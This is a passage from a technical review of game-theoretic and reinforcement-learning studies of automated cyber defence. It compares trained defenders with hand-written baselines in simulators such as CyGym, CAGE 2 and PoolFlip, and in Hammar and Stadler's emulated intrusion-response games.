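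All seven attackers are versions of the training scripts with different intervals or burst lengths, and none of them learns. Some of the defenders' success may come from how their moves happen to line up with the attackers'. A defender that moves every four steps keeps control throughout and earns 50 when its moves are aligned with those of an attacker that moves every eight. Against an attacker that moves every six steps, the same defender earns between 17 and 33, depending on the alignment. Cadet and colleagues observe that the defenders do best when the attacker's new interval is a multiple of four.

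The held-out test includes no hand-written defender, but a separate comparison of heuristics uses one of the same attackers, which checks every eight steps and immediately retakes the resource. Against this attacker, a defender that becomes more likely to move over time scored 23.8, almost as much as the 70% variant.

The training pool of attackers was also fixed, so the experiment measures how well a defender copes with varied scripts and provides little evidence about equilibrium play. In a further experiment with a much smaller penalty for checking, the researchers added past versions of the learned policy to the pool. Performance against the scripts fell, and trained opponents reached a stalemate in which each kept checking and retaking the resource. With the smaller penalty, the best heuristic also changed to checking at every step and responding immediately to a loss.

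### When the defender doesn't know who is attacking

In the experiments so far, the defender knows the attacker's goals and abilities. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) studies a defender who knows only how likely each type of attacker is. Each type of attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender chooses its actions, and picks its best response. "Bayesian" refers to the uncertainty about types, "Stackelberg" to the defender's commitment to those action probabilities, and "Markov" to a state that changes during the game.

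The defender's best strategy depends on the types of attacker, as a small example shows. Suppose a website can run on either of two databases, and the defender loses 10 from a successful attack on the first and 6 from one on the second. If the attacker can exploit both, the defender has to randomise, as in the three-route game, and loses 3.75 on average. Now suppose there are two equally common types of attacker, and each can exploit only one database. The defender should always run the second database and lose 3 on average, because the attackers who can exploit only the first cannot change their skills in response. But if more than 62.5% of attackers can exploit the second database, always running it loses more on average than randomising.

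In the researchers' main test, a web application runs on Python or PHP and one of two databases, which gives four configurations. At regular intervals, the defender either keeps the current configuration or switches to another. The penalty for switching depends on both the old and the new configuration. The three attacker types are a database specialist with 269 possible attacks, an unskilled attacker with 34 and a mainstream hacker with 48, all from a public list of vulnerabilities.

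Their method resembles Nash Q-learning, but it keeps separate values for each attacker type and calculates a Stackelberg equilibrium in each state. They prove that it converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game. Training requires a simulation of the attackers, including their payoffs.

The learned policy outperformed uniform random switching in all four states. The best earlier fixed strategy, which ignored the current configuration when choosing the next, used only two of the four states, and the learned policy did better in both. A learner that did not model the attacker's response matched the learned policy in two states but did badly in another. Each time that learner settled on a promising move, the attacker changed its response, and the learner earned less than uniform switching. Sengupta and Kambhampati also tested their method on placing intrusion detectors in a small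 cloud network. It beat uniform choice and the simpler learner in at least one of three states, and the other results were similar.

### What small games can show

Each player has at most 11 choices per step in the moving-target game and three in PoolFlip, so training a good best response is much easier than in CyGym, where one action can involve any subset of machines. Researchers can also repeat the whole calculation under different assumptions, as Eghtesad and colleagues did for four combinations of goals. The results here are for a probe cost of 0.1.

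| What the attacker wants | What the defender wants | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control servers | Keep servers working | 30.9 | 90.8 |
| Control servers | Keep the attacker out | 26.9 | 98.2 |
| Control or disable servers | Keep servers working | about 58 | about 87 |
| Control or disable servers | Keep the attacker out | 74.2 | 97.8 |

In the second row, both players earn what they would if neither ever acted. This defender loses nothing from downtime, so it can reimage freely, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. In *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, Jones, Outkin and colleagues prove that when moving-target defence is added to FlipIt, some defender strategy likewise drives a rational attacker out of the game. In the last row, both players do well because offline servers reduce neither player's payoff. The attacker's payoff varies between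 these rows by far more than the 19 points that training saved in the main experiment, so a defender that misjudges the attacker's goals could choose the wrong strategy however well it trains.

The games also leave out much of what makes network defence difficult. In the main moving-target experiments, the defender sees every probe and there are no false alarms. The servers are also independent, so taking one doesn't help an attacker take another. The defender never has to isolate a machine to stop an intruder from spreading, or work out which machine the intruder came from.

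## Experiments in simulated enterprise networks

In a simulated enterprise network, an intruder can spread from one machine to the next. The defender acts on unreliable alerts and loses working time with every repair. CyGym offers the most direct comparison with a fixed schedule. The equilibrium defence scored far better than regular scans and resets, mainly because its defensive actions took less off its score. In one version of the game, the attacker gained more against the equilibrium defence than against the schedule. Most other studies that trained both sides left out a hand-written defence, a newly trained attacker, or both.

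### CyGym's Volt Typhoon scenario

Lanier and Vorobeychik based their test scenario on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for long, stealthy intrusions. US agencies say the group has been compromising critical US infrastructure since at least mid-2021.

The simulated network starts with ten machines running Windows Server. Three are domain controllers, which manage accounts and logins for the rest of the network. The machines run services such as remote desktop access and a virtual private network (VPN), and two known vulnerabilities give the attacker ways in. The attacker holds 40% of the machines when an episode begins. It also owns five outside machines that connect to the network and that the defender can never clean. Once the attacker controls a domain controller, all its later exploits succeed.

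An episode lasts 30 steps. At each step, both players choose an action simultaneously, and the simulator carries out the attacker's first. Machines join and leave at random, up to a maximum of 20. New machines tend to connect to those that already have many connections, which creates a few hubs, as in many real networks.

The defender's alerts come from an anomaly detector trained on normal traffic before the attack starts. Probes and exploits add traffic, so the attacker's choice of actions affects how easily the defender can detect the attack.

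| Player | Action | Payoff per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Clean | +0.30 if the attacker held the machine, −0.01 if not |
| Defender | Save a checkpoint | −0.50 |
| Defender | Restore the network from the last checkpoint | −1.00 |
| Defender | Upgrade software | −1.00 |
| Defender | Scan for anomalies | −0.50 |
| Defender | Block or unblock connections | −0.50 |
| Attacker | Exploit | +1.00 for each machine taken, +10.00 if through a domain controller |
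| Attacker | Probe | +0.10 for each machine discovered |

The defender also earns 1 point for each job its machines complete. Cleaning, restoring and upgrading keep machines busy for a while, and restoring also discards any work done since the checkpoint. Either player can do nothing without penalty.

### The equilibrium defence against a fixed schedule

Lanier and Vorobeychik trained both the attacker and the defender with DOAR, their version of double oracle. They compared the equilibrium defence with random actions, with doing nothing, and with a schedule that scans every 7 days and resets the whole network every 30. Against the equilibrium attacker, the equilibrium defence scored −14.7, doing nothing scored −38.4 and the schedule scored −442.2. Random actions also did worse than the equilibrium defence.

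An equilibrium defence should beat every alternative in this test, so the result only confirms, as Lanier and Vorobeychik point out, that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. It confirms this only for the alternatives they tried.

The attacker's payoffs rank the defences differently. The table also includes the zero-day version of the game, described below.

| Version | Attacker | Equilibrium defence | Random defence | No defence | Schedule |
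|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equilibrium | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Standard | Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| Standard | Does nothing | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |
| Zero-day | Equilibrium | 612 | 645 | 954 | 780 |
| Zero-day | Random | 468 | 712 | 709 | 539 |
| Zero-day | Does nothing | 240 | 602 | 598 | 483 |

In the standard version, the schedule reduced the equilibrium attacker's gain by 34% compared with no defence, while the equilibrium defence increased it by 4%. The equilibrium defence still scored better than the schedule, but only because it cost the defender less.

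Most of that gain came from the machines the attacker held at the start. An attacker that did nothing still earned 971 points against the equilibrium defence, 73% of what the active attacker earned. Attacking added 357 points against this defence, almost the same as with no defence (356), but only 138 against the schedule.

However, an attacker could gain more than 840 against the schedule. An attacker choosing random actions earned 1,044, so the equilibrium attacker was far from a best response. Lanier and Vorobeychik did not train an attacker specifically against the schedule. Such an attacker might have learned to concentrate its activity just after each reset.

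The ranking of the defences also depends on how much weight the defender gives to intrusions. In CyGym's formal model, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from the machines it has compromised. The reported payoffs seem to use a different weighting. In the zero-day version, the defender lost only 32 points while the attacker gained 612. Completed work could not have offset a large loss, because it counts for only a hundredth of its usual value in that version. The published settings include a scale factor of 30 for compromised machines, which may apply only to the attacker.

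Suppose an organisation counted an extra loss of w points for every point the attacker gained. Against the equilibrium attacker, it would lose 14.7 + 1,328w points with the equilibrium defence and 442.2 + 840w with the schedule, so the schedule would be better whenever w was above about 0.88. This threshold would be higher against an attacker that had learned to exploit the schedule, and a defender trained for the new payoffs would probably behave differently. But an organisation that cared that much about intrusions should not adopt the defence trained for CyGym's original payoffs.

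### Zero-day exploits as private information

A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the defender doesn't yet know about. Game theory normally assumes that each player knows the other's possible actions, so Lanier and Vorobeychik model the exploit as private information. Both players know a probability distribution over the exploits that might exist, but only the attacker knows which one it holds. Using any other unknown exploit carries an infinite penalty, so the attacker never does. Once the attacker uses its zero-day, the defender learns about it and can respond to it like any other exploit.

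The solution is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. The attacker has a policy for each exploit it might hold, while the defender needs a strategy that does well on average over all of them. For example, if the exploit is equally likely to work on the remote desktop service or the VPN, the attacker knows which to target, but the defender has to protect both until the first attack reveals which is vulnerable. An exploit left out of the distribution has no influence on the defence, so the model covers uncertainty about a known range of threats but not unforeseen ones.

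In the main zero-day test, the attacker has one exploit that both sides know about and one zero-day. The defender's payoffs were as follows.

| Attacker | Equilibrium defence | Random defence | No defence | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −32.4 | −73.2 | −108.4 | −1,500.1 |
| Random | −23.7 | −62.1 | −68.1 | −1,470.8 |

The second row is better evidence for the equilibrium defence than the first, because in theory an equilibrium strategy need not be the best choice against an attacker that acts at random.

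In this version the equilibrium defence also limited the attacker. The equilibrium attacker earned 612 points against it, 780 against the schedule and 954 against no defence. The improvement came from removing the attacker's initial footholds. An attacker that did nothing earned 240 against the equilibrium defence, 60% less than with no defence. Attacking added 372 points to that, slightly more than the 356 it added with no defence, perhaps because the attacker could retake machines the defender had cleaned.

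The equilibrium defender is more protective in the zero-day version, where it doesn't know which exploits the attacker has. But that version also reduces the value of completed work to a hundredth, so interrupting machines for repairs sacrifices much less value. In separate tests, Lanier and Vorobeychik found that the defender acts more often when work is worth less. The lower value of work could therefore explain much of the difference between the two versions.

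They also varied the number of zero-days the attacker might hold. When the total number of vulnerabilities stayed fixed, a longer list of possible exploits meant that each worked on fewer machines, and the attacker did worse. When the number of vulnerabilities grew with the list, the attacker did better. In both cases, telling the defender which exploit the attacker held helped most, at least proportionally, when the list was short.

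### How strong are the baselines?

In the zero-day version, the schedule lost 1,500 points against the equilibrium attacker and 1,486 against an attacker that did nothing. About 99% of the loss would therefore have occurred without any new attack, so the schedule's predictability explains little of its poor score.

The listed penalties don't explain such a large loss. If each step represents a day, an episode includes four scans and one reset, which would lose 60 points on a full network of 20 machines. Even restoring all 20 machines at every step would lose only 600. Lost work hardly counts in this version, so it can't account for the rest. The evaluation may have run for more than 30 steps or multiplied the penalties. Without knowing which, it is hard to say what the schedule's loss would mean for a real organisation.

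Doing nothing scored far better than the schedule in both versions of the game, so it is the harder baseline to beat. The equilibrium defence outscored doing nothing by 23.7 points in the standard version and 76.0 in the zero-day version. Its margins over the schedule were much larger, at 427.5 and 1,467.7 points.

The payoffs also suggest a better hand-written rule. If the attacker holds a machine with probability p, cleaning it earns the defender

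0.30p − 0.01(1 − p)

on average, before counting lost working time. This is positive whenever p is above about 3.2%. At the start of an episode, when the attacker holds four of the ten machines, cleaning all of them would earn 4 × 0.30 − 6 × 0.01 = 1.14 points. A rule could clean any machine with a high anomaly score, or clean the domain controllers first. Lanier and Vorobeychik tested neither rule, and they tried only one schedule. A schedule that used cheap cleaning instead of scans and full resets might have done much better.

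The margins of error, given as standard deviations, don't help to judge the smaller gaps. They are 0.003 or less for the equilibrium attacker's payoffs, even though machines join and leave the network at random. For the random attacker, they are as high as 78 when the defender also acts at random. The tiny margins almost certainly leave out the variation between training runs, and another run might have produced a different equilibrium.

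CyGym therefore provides good evidence that the trained defence beats an expensive schedule under the simulator's payoffs, but much weaker evidence that equilibrium training beats a sensible fixed rule. The later exploitability figures from Lanier and colleagues don't resolve this question because they cover only a fixed pool of attackers.

### Training responses with several algorithms

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) extended double oracle so that several learning algorithms can supply the best responses, an approach they call *multiple response oracles*. The policies from all the algorithms enter one shared payoff table.

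Using several algorithms makes training less likely to miss a good response, but only if the algorithms have different weaknesses. In the earlier three-route example, double oracle stopped at a bad defence because the attacker's training never found route 2. A second algorithm that found that route would have exposed the error. The shared table also lets researchers compare defence methods. A policy with a poor average score may still be part of the equilibrium if it stops an attack that the others miss.

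#### Faster training through reward shaping

Each best response takes a lot of computation, so Palmer and colleagues use *potential-based reward shaping* to speed up training. A function Φ gives each state a score for how promising it looks. When the state changes from s to s′, the learner receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for one term from the first state and one from the last. The player can't influence the first state, and the last term is zero if the final state's potential is zero. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

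CyGym shapes its attacker's reward in the same way, using the share of machines the attacker holds as the potential. With γ = 0.99, going from four machines out of ten to five earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095, multiplied by a small weight. Losing that machine gives 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104, multiplied by the same weight. The attacker therefore can't profit by repeatedly losing and retaking a machine, as it could if it received a bonus for each machine it took.

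Many simulators use hand-designed rewards that don't have this property. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) warns that rewards combining many bonuses and penalties can lead defenders to worse and riskier policies. In its tests, sparse rewards tied closely to the defender's goal worked better. The risk is smaller when researchers train an attacker only to test a defence, because they can still judge the finished attack by the original measure. In the CAGE 2 tests described earlier, attackers trained with a staged reward found weaknesses in KEEP that those trained with the original reward had missed.

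#### What the exploitability figures show

*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for the multiple-response approach, which the defence company BAE Systems developed. Miles also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The tests used CAGE 2 and PrimAITE, another simulator for training cyber-defence agents. Exploitability here is the extra payoff that a newly trained attacker earns over the current attackers against the same defence.

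| Simulator | How the new attacker learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

A genetic algorithm repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful strategies in a population. The two simulators use different scoring scales, so the rows aren't comparable.

True exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current strategy. The result of −12.50 means the new attacker earned 12.5 points less than the existing ones. Training did not produce a better attack, which is encouraging for the defence but doesn't prove that none exists. Miles describes the change as a 132% reduction, although true exploitability can't fall by more than 100%.

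Exploitability can also fall much more than the defence improves. In the three-route game, double oracle starts with the sensor on route 1 and an attacker who takes it. The attacker gains nothing but could gain 6 by switching to route 2, so exploitability is 6. At equilibrium, exploitability is 0, but the defender's worst-case loss has fallen only from 6 to 3.75. The rest of the drop comes from the current attacker, who has improved and has less to gain by switching. Miles reports only the differences between attackers, so the defender's worst-case loss could have fallen much less than exploitability did.

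Unlike the CyGym comparison, these results include newly trained attackers. But Miles compares the defence only with its own starting point, not with a fixed heuristic tested in the same way.

### Joint training without a separate test

Xie and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender with a Nash Q-Network, which uses equilibrium calculations to guide both sides' learning. After 1,000 rounds of training in a modified version of CAGE 2, they tested the defender against the scripted B-line attacker. The defender scored −5,663 on average over episodes of 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 4,350. They did not compare it with a hand-written defender or test it against a newly trained attacker.

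B-line disrupted the server about 107 times per episode, with a range of 0 to 539. At 10 points each, these disruptions reduced the defender's score by about 1,070 points. By Xie and colleagues' own definition, the count covers the attacker's successes, although they describe the disruptions as successful attacks by the defender.

The score averages about −566 per 100 steps. The CardiffUni defender scored about −14 over 100 steps against the same script. The comparison is rough because the simulator versions differ and a defender may lose points faster late in a long episode, when the network is already badly compromised. Still, the gap is so large that the Nash Q-Network probably didn't learn a strong defence.

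Xie and colleagues conclude that their policies outperform a heuristic baseline, but they don't report a score for a hand-written defender. Their main evidence of progress is that the defender's average reward rose by about 3.8 points per training round. The attacker was learning at the same time, so the rise could reflect a better defender, a worse attacker or both.

CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE 2, comes with two simple defenders called Monitor and Restore. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compares them with three trained defenders, all of which did significantly better against B-line. The best one combined preventive measures with a fast response to intrusions. Unlike the work by Xie and colleagues, this study includes hand-written baselines, but its attacker never adapts. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber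 Defence Environment*, analysed the entries to the original challenge and found that the defenders' strategies varied with the attacker's. A defender's success against B-line may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance against a different attacker.

#### Attacks on a service with many ports

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) uses deep Q-learning to train both an attacker and a defender in a simpler game. A single machine has 10 to 15 ports, the numbered channels through which it offers services, and three to seven of them are vulnerable. To break in, the attacker must send at least 300 requests to one vulnerable port from a single address. It can change address to avoid detection, but this resets the count.

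The defender can limit traffic from an address or to a port, set traps, or close a port. Ordinary traffic makes the attack harder to spot, and the defender loses points for blocking legitimate requests. The defender also loses 8 points for limiting traffic from an address, 12 for limiting traffic to a port and 40 for closing a port. The attacker gains 100 points for breaking in and loses 80 for hitting a trap.

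Under the main settings, with a trap probability of 60%, the attacker almost never won. When Shahid and colleagues set this probability to zero, the attacker won more often. The defender could still hold the attacker back by limiting traffic more aggressively, but this also affected more legitimate users.

The attacker may have failed partly because it did not learn effectively, like the chess exploiter described earlier. Its main reward comes only after a long series of requests, which may have made learning difficult. Shahid and colleagues found that raising the requirement to 400 requests slowed the attacker's learning and reduced its success. The same difficulty could already have limited its learning at 300 requests.

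A simple rule would probably also stop most attacks in this game without any training, if the defender could count requests and act in time. Every successful attack needs at least 300 requests from one address to one port, so the defender could limit any address that gets close to that number. Changing address wouldn't help the attacker, because its progress towards 300 requests would restart too. Shahid and colleagues did not test a hand-written defence or train a new attacker against the finished defender.

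### What each study compared

The table summarises these comparisons and adds the two timing games from the previous section, which also tested hand-written defenders. Only the moving-target study by Eghtesad and colleagues started from hand-written defences and then trained attackers against both the hand-written and the learned defences, but the same process trained the attackers and the learned defences. None of these studies used a separate method to train an attacker against the finished equilibrium defence, which would be a stronger test.

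| Study | Game | Baseline | Measure | Result | New attacker trained against the finished defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and Vorobeychik | CyGym, standard | Schedule; no defence | Defender's payoff against the equilibrium attacker | −14.7, compared with −442.2 and −38.4 | No |
| Lanier and Vorobeychik | CyGym, zero-day | Schedule; no defence | Same | −32.4, compared with −1,500.1 and −108.4 | No |
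| Miles | CAGE 2 | The defence before this training | Extra payoff of a new attacker | Fell from 39.52 to −12.50 | Yes, within the same framework |
| Miles | PrimAITE | The defence before this training | Same | Fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036 | Yes, within the same framework |
| Xie and colleagues | Modified CAGE 2 | None | Defender's score against B-line | −5,663, with nothing to compare it with | No |
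| *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* | CybORG | Two hand-written defenders | Defender's score against B-line | Trained defenders significantly better | No |
| Shahid and colleagues | Service with many ports | None | Attacker's win rate | Near zero, with nothing to compare it with | No |
| Cadet and colleagues | PoolFlip | Best hand-written defender | Average score against five scripts | 31.1, compared with 13.8 | No, but tested on seven new scripts |
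| Eghtesad and colleagues | Moving-target defence | Hand-written defenders | Payoff of the best attacker found | Fell from about 67 to about 48 | Yes, within the same training process |

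## Evidence from emulated networks and from practice

A simulator calculates what happens on a network from rules its designers chose. An emulation runs real servers, attack tools and intrusion detection software on virtual machines, and the detection software generates the defender's alerts. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) models an emulated network but tests its defenders only in simulation. It describes a proper evaluation on the emulated network as a major project "without much precedent".

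Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have done much of the work combining equilibrium training with emulation. They began in 2020 with a small simulated game. In 2022 they moved to a game about timing, using alert statistics they measured on an emulated network.

### The 2020 game

In the four-node game described earlier, Hammar and Stadler give each node one detection value and a defence value for each of four attack types, all between 0 and 9. Each attack raises the attacker's strength in that type by one, and the attacker takes the node once its strength exceeds the defence. The probability that the defender detects a failed attack is one tenth of the detection value, and detection ends the game.

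Suppose a node has a defence value of 3 and a detection value of 2. The attacker needs four attacks and must escape detection on the first three, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. Raising the defence value by one lowers this to 41%, while raising the detection value by one lowers it to 34%.

The scripted attacker always builds on whichever visible attack is already strongest, which helps explain why the defence trained against it was mostly deterministic, unlike the self-play policies. Hammar and Stadler conclude that deterministic policies fail against opponents that adapt, but they didn't test the script-trained defender against the self-play attacker, so they didn't measure how much it would lose.

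They also chose all the detection probabilities themselves. On a real network, a defender sees a stream of alerts, many caused by ordinary users.

### Intrusion response as a stopping game

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, reduce intrusion response to a question of when to act. In an *optimal stopping* problem, a player watches evidence arrive and chooses the moment to take an action. Here both players face such a problem. The attacker can "stop" twice, first to begin an intrusion and then to end it. The defender has seven stops, which it has to use in a fixed order:

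1. Revoke user certificates and recover accounts that the attacker may have compromised.
2. Block the internet addresses that the detection system has flagged.
3. Drop traffic that triggers alerts, adding one of four priority levels with each stop (stops 3 to 6).
4. Block all incoming traffic at the gateway (stop 7), which ends the game and also cuts off every client.

Each stop makes an ongoing intrusion more likely to fail. The game is zero-sum. The defender earns points for each stop it uses during an intrusion, and loses points for each stop it uses when there is none and for each step of an intrusion in which it does nothing. The points gained or lost for a stop are inversely proportional to the number of stops remaining, so the later, more drastic actions count for more.

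The attacker sees everything the defender sees, as well as the defender's past actions, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The defender sees only alerts and never learns for certain whether an intrusion is under way.

#### The defender's belief

The defender summarises all its past alerts in one number, the probability b that an intrusion is under way. At each step it first adjusts b for the chance that the attacker has just started or ended an intrusion. It then observes a total o, the number of alerts weighted by priority, and applies Bayes' rule:

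new b = b f(o | intrusion) / [b f(o | intrusion) + (1 − b) f(o | no intrusion)]

Here f is the probability of seeing that total in each case. If b is 0.10 and the total is five times as likely during an intrusion as without one, the belief rises to 0.36. A second such total raises it to 0.74 (ignoring the first adjustment). If the second total is instead half as likely during an intrusion as without one, the belief falls to 0.22. A burst of false alarms therefore need not trigger a response if the next few steps are quiet.

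The first adjustment requires an assumption about the attacker's strategy. If the real attacker behaves differently, the belief will be wrong even if the alert statistics are accurate.

#### Why the best response is a threshold

The defender's best response to a given attacker strategy is to act when the belief reaches a threshold. The reason is easiest to see when the defender has one stop left and the attacker starts and ends intrusions with fixed probabilities.

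The expected payoff of any fixed plan is linear in the defender's belief that there is an intrusion. The defender picks the best plan at each belief, so its best payoff is the maximum of many straight lines, which is a convex curve. One of those lines is the payoff for stopping now. If stopping is best at two different beliefs, the curve meets this line at both. Between them, the curve can't rise above the line because it is convex, and it can't fall below the line because the defender could always stop. Stopping is therefore best at every belief in between. It is also best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, so the defender should stop whenever its belief is at or above some threshold.

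For several stops, the theorem of Hammar and Stadler says that there are thresholds

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇

where the defender with l stops left should act once its belief reaches αₗ. The first stop has the lowest threshold and the last has the highest. Suppose a false alarm loses 10/l points, a stop during an intrusion earns 20/l, and waiting during an intrusion loses 5. A defender that considers only the current step should act at a belief of about 0.15 with seven stops left, but 0.29 with one. The full calculation also accounts for later steps.

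The theorem assumes that a higher alert total is always stronger evidence of an intrusion, meaning that the ratio f(o | intrusion) / f(o | no intrusion) never falls as the alert total o rises. Almost all pairs of alert totals in the measured data satisfied this condition. The condition could fail against an intruder who disables the alerts, because an unusually quiet network would then be suspicious.

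The attacker's best response also has thresholds, but they apply to the probability that the defender is about to act. The attacker delays starting an intrusion while this probability is high, and abandons one in progress once it becomes too high.

### Learning the thresholds

These results greatly reduce the search. A best response needs only seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker, who has one threshold before an intrusion and one during it for each number of stops the defender has left. Hammar and Stadler use this in Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP), a version of fictitious play that works as follows:

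1. Start with random thresholds for both players.
2. To improve one player's thresholds, nudge all of them up or down at random. Simulate the game with these nudges and again with the opposite ones, then move the thresholds in the direction that scored better. Repeat until the updates have produced an approximate best response.
3. Add the result to a list of that player's past best responses. The player's new strategy is to draw from this list at random.
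4. Repeat for both players until neither can gain much from a new best response.

Step 2 needs only two simulated estimates per update, however many thresholds there are. T-FP replaces the sharp cutoff with a steep curve so that small changes in a threshold produce small changes in the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender acts with probability 0.02 at a belief of 0.45 and 0.98 at a belief of 0.55.

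The final defence combines many thresholds, so the defender is less predictable than with any single threshold. T-FP converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, which doesn't use the threshold structure. Each training run had 500 rounds and took about five hours.

### Measuring alerts on an emulated network

The emulated network has 31 components, including web servers, databases and a gateway. It runs Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system. An average of 20 new clients arrive in each 30-second step, and their use of the services triggers some false alerts. During an intrusion, the attacker runs one command per step, chosen at random from a list of 25 scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits.

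Hammar and Stadler recorded the alert totals for 23,000 steps, the equivalent of eight days, and fitted one probability distribution for steps with an intrusion and another for steps without. Most totals were below 1,000 in both cases, but much higher totals were more common during intrusions. The simulator draws its alerts from these distributions during training. Hammar and Stadler then tested the trained strategies back in the emulated network, where each action runs real commands and the defender reads real logs.

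*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) compares the learned defence with two practical rules. One uses a stop whenever there is any alert, and the other uses a stop each time Snort has dropped 100 packets. A third baseline, which is given the exact start time of the intrusion, serves as an ideal.

| Defence | Average length of an intrusion | Client traffic blocked | Attack traffic blocked |
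|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by T-FP | 2 steps | Slightly more than the Snort rule | Most |
| Snort rule | 3 steps | Least | Less than T-FP |
| Act on any alert | Close to 0 | Most | Least |

The learned defence shortened the average intrusion from about 90 seconds to 60 but blocked slightly more legitimate traffic. Intrusion length is a poor measure by itself, as the any-alert rule shows. That rule tends to use all seven stops before an intrusion has begun, which shuts the network to everyone. This may also explain why it blocked so little attack traffic.

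As training continued, the learned defence's score improved while the scores of both practical rules fell. The attacker was trained against the T-FP defender rather than these rules, so an attacker trained against the Snort rule might have reduced that rule's score further.

However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from equilibrium training, because the learned defence also combines evidence over time, while the Snort rule only counts dropped packets. A hand-written rule that calculated the same belief and acted when it reached, say, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would have been a closer comparison. The theorem suggests that such a rule could do well against an attacker with predictable timing.

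The learned strategies performed almost as well on the emulated network as in the simulator. This is good evidence that reducing a network of 31 components to "intrusion" or "no intrusion" loses little in this game. But the simulator's alert statistics came from the same emulated network, so the test doesn't show how the strategies would perform on a network with different users or software. The emulated tests also used only five games after each training round, compared with 500 in the simulator.

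Hammar and Stadler did not run the strategies on the infrastructure that the emulation copies, for safety reasons. They also acknowledge that the 2022 model is simplistic, because players choose only when to act and not what to do. The attacker adapts its timing but picks its commands at random, so it never learns which exploits trigger the fewest alerts.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) extends the same cycle of measuring, training and testing to other problems, such as keeping a service running while some of its servers are compromised. According to Hammar, earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been validated only by mathematical analysis or in simulation.

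### When the model of the opponent is wrong

In 2017, many organisations treated the NotPetya malware as ransomware when its purpose was to destroy data, and this mistake delayed effective responses. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate a game in which both players may have the wrong model.

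The network has 64 servers. Each attack has some probability of compromising one more server. The defender can recover all the servers at once, but this interrupts service. The defender doesn't know how many servers are compromised, and it may be wrong about how often attacks succeed, how many clients are using the network, or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. The attacker may also have the wrong model of the game.

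In their method, Conjectural Online Learning (COL), each player starts with a list of candidate models, called conjectures, and a probability for each. At every step, the player does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the conjectures that best predicted its latest observation.
2. It draws one conjecture according to these probabilities and uses it to predict the opponent's strategy.
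3. It simulates the next few steps under that conjecture, assuming that it will follow a simple base strategy afterwards, and takes the action with the best expected result.

The true model need not be on the list. In that case the player can't learn the truth, but its probabilities concentrate on the conjectures that fit the observations best. The measure of fit is the average of

ln[P(observation | true model) / P(observation | conjecture)]

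and lower values are better. For example, suppose alerts occur in 30% of steps, but the defender considers only 10% and 50% possible. The measure is 0.154 for the first conjecture and 0.082 for the second, so the defender will come to believe 50%. It ends up overestimating the alert rate, however much data it collects.

#### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The game's solution concept is a version of *Berk-Nash equilibrium*. Each player responds as well as it can given its conjectures and limited planning, and the conjectures are the available ones that best fit the observations the players' behaviour produces. The defender's beliefs about the network's state must also follow a stable long-run pattern.

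If COL settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but Hammar and colleagues do not prove that it always settles. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player might gain a lot by switching strategies but not know it because its model is wrong. The defender therefore loses the minimax guarantee, even though this game is zero-sum.

They do prove a bound on the error from limited planning, provided the conjectures correctly predict the steps that the player simulates. If the player looks ℓ steps ahead, its error is at most

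2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

times the error of the base strategy's estimated cost. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 18 for one step and doesn't fall below 1 until the player looks 29 steps ahead. The computation grows exponentially with ℓ, so the bound says little about the short horizons that a defender could afford.

#### What the researchers tested

Four of the five test scenarios ran only in simulation, with alert statistics measured on an emulated network. The defender took five steps to identify the correct one of two conjectures about how far ahead the attacker plans, and 18 steps when the two conjectures were about the number of clients. It took longer with more conjectures, and its conjecture never settled when the number of clients changed at every step. As expected, the defender's costs rose with the error in its conjecture. In one scenario, neither player's list of conjectures included the true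 probability of a successful attack, and the defender again came to assign most of its probability to the best-fitting values.

COL took from 7 minutes to over three hours to converge, depending on the number of conjectures. Neural fictitious self-play took about 15 hours and ordinary fictitious play about 80. Hammar and colleagues caution that the times aren't directly comparable because the two fictitious play methods search for a different kind of equilibrium than COL does.

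The fifth scenario ran on the emulated network and compared COL with Snort. The attacker attacked at every step and disguised its address, and the defender decided whether to block the address behind each alert. After 50 steps, the mix of alerts changed.

| Alert | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
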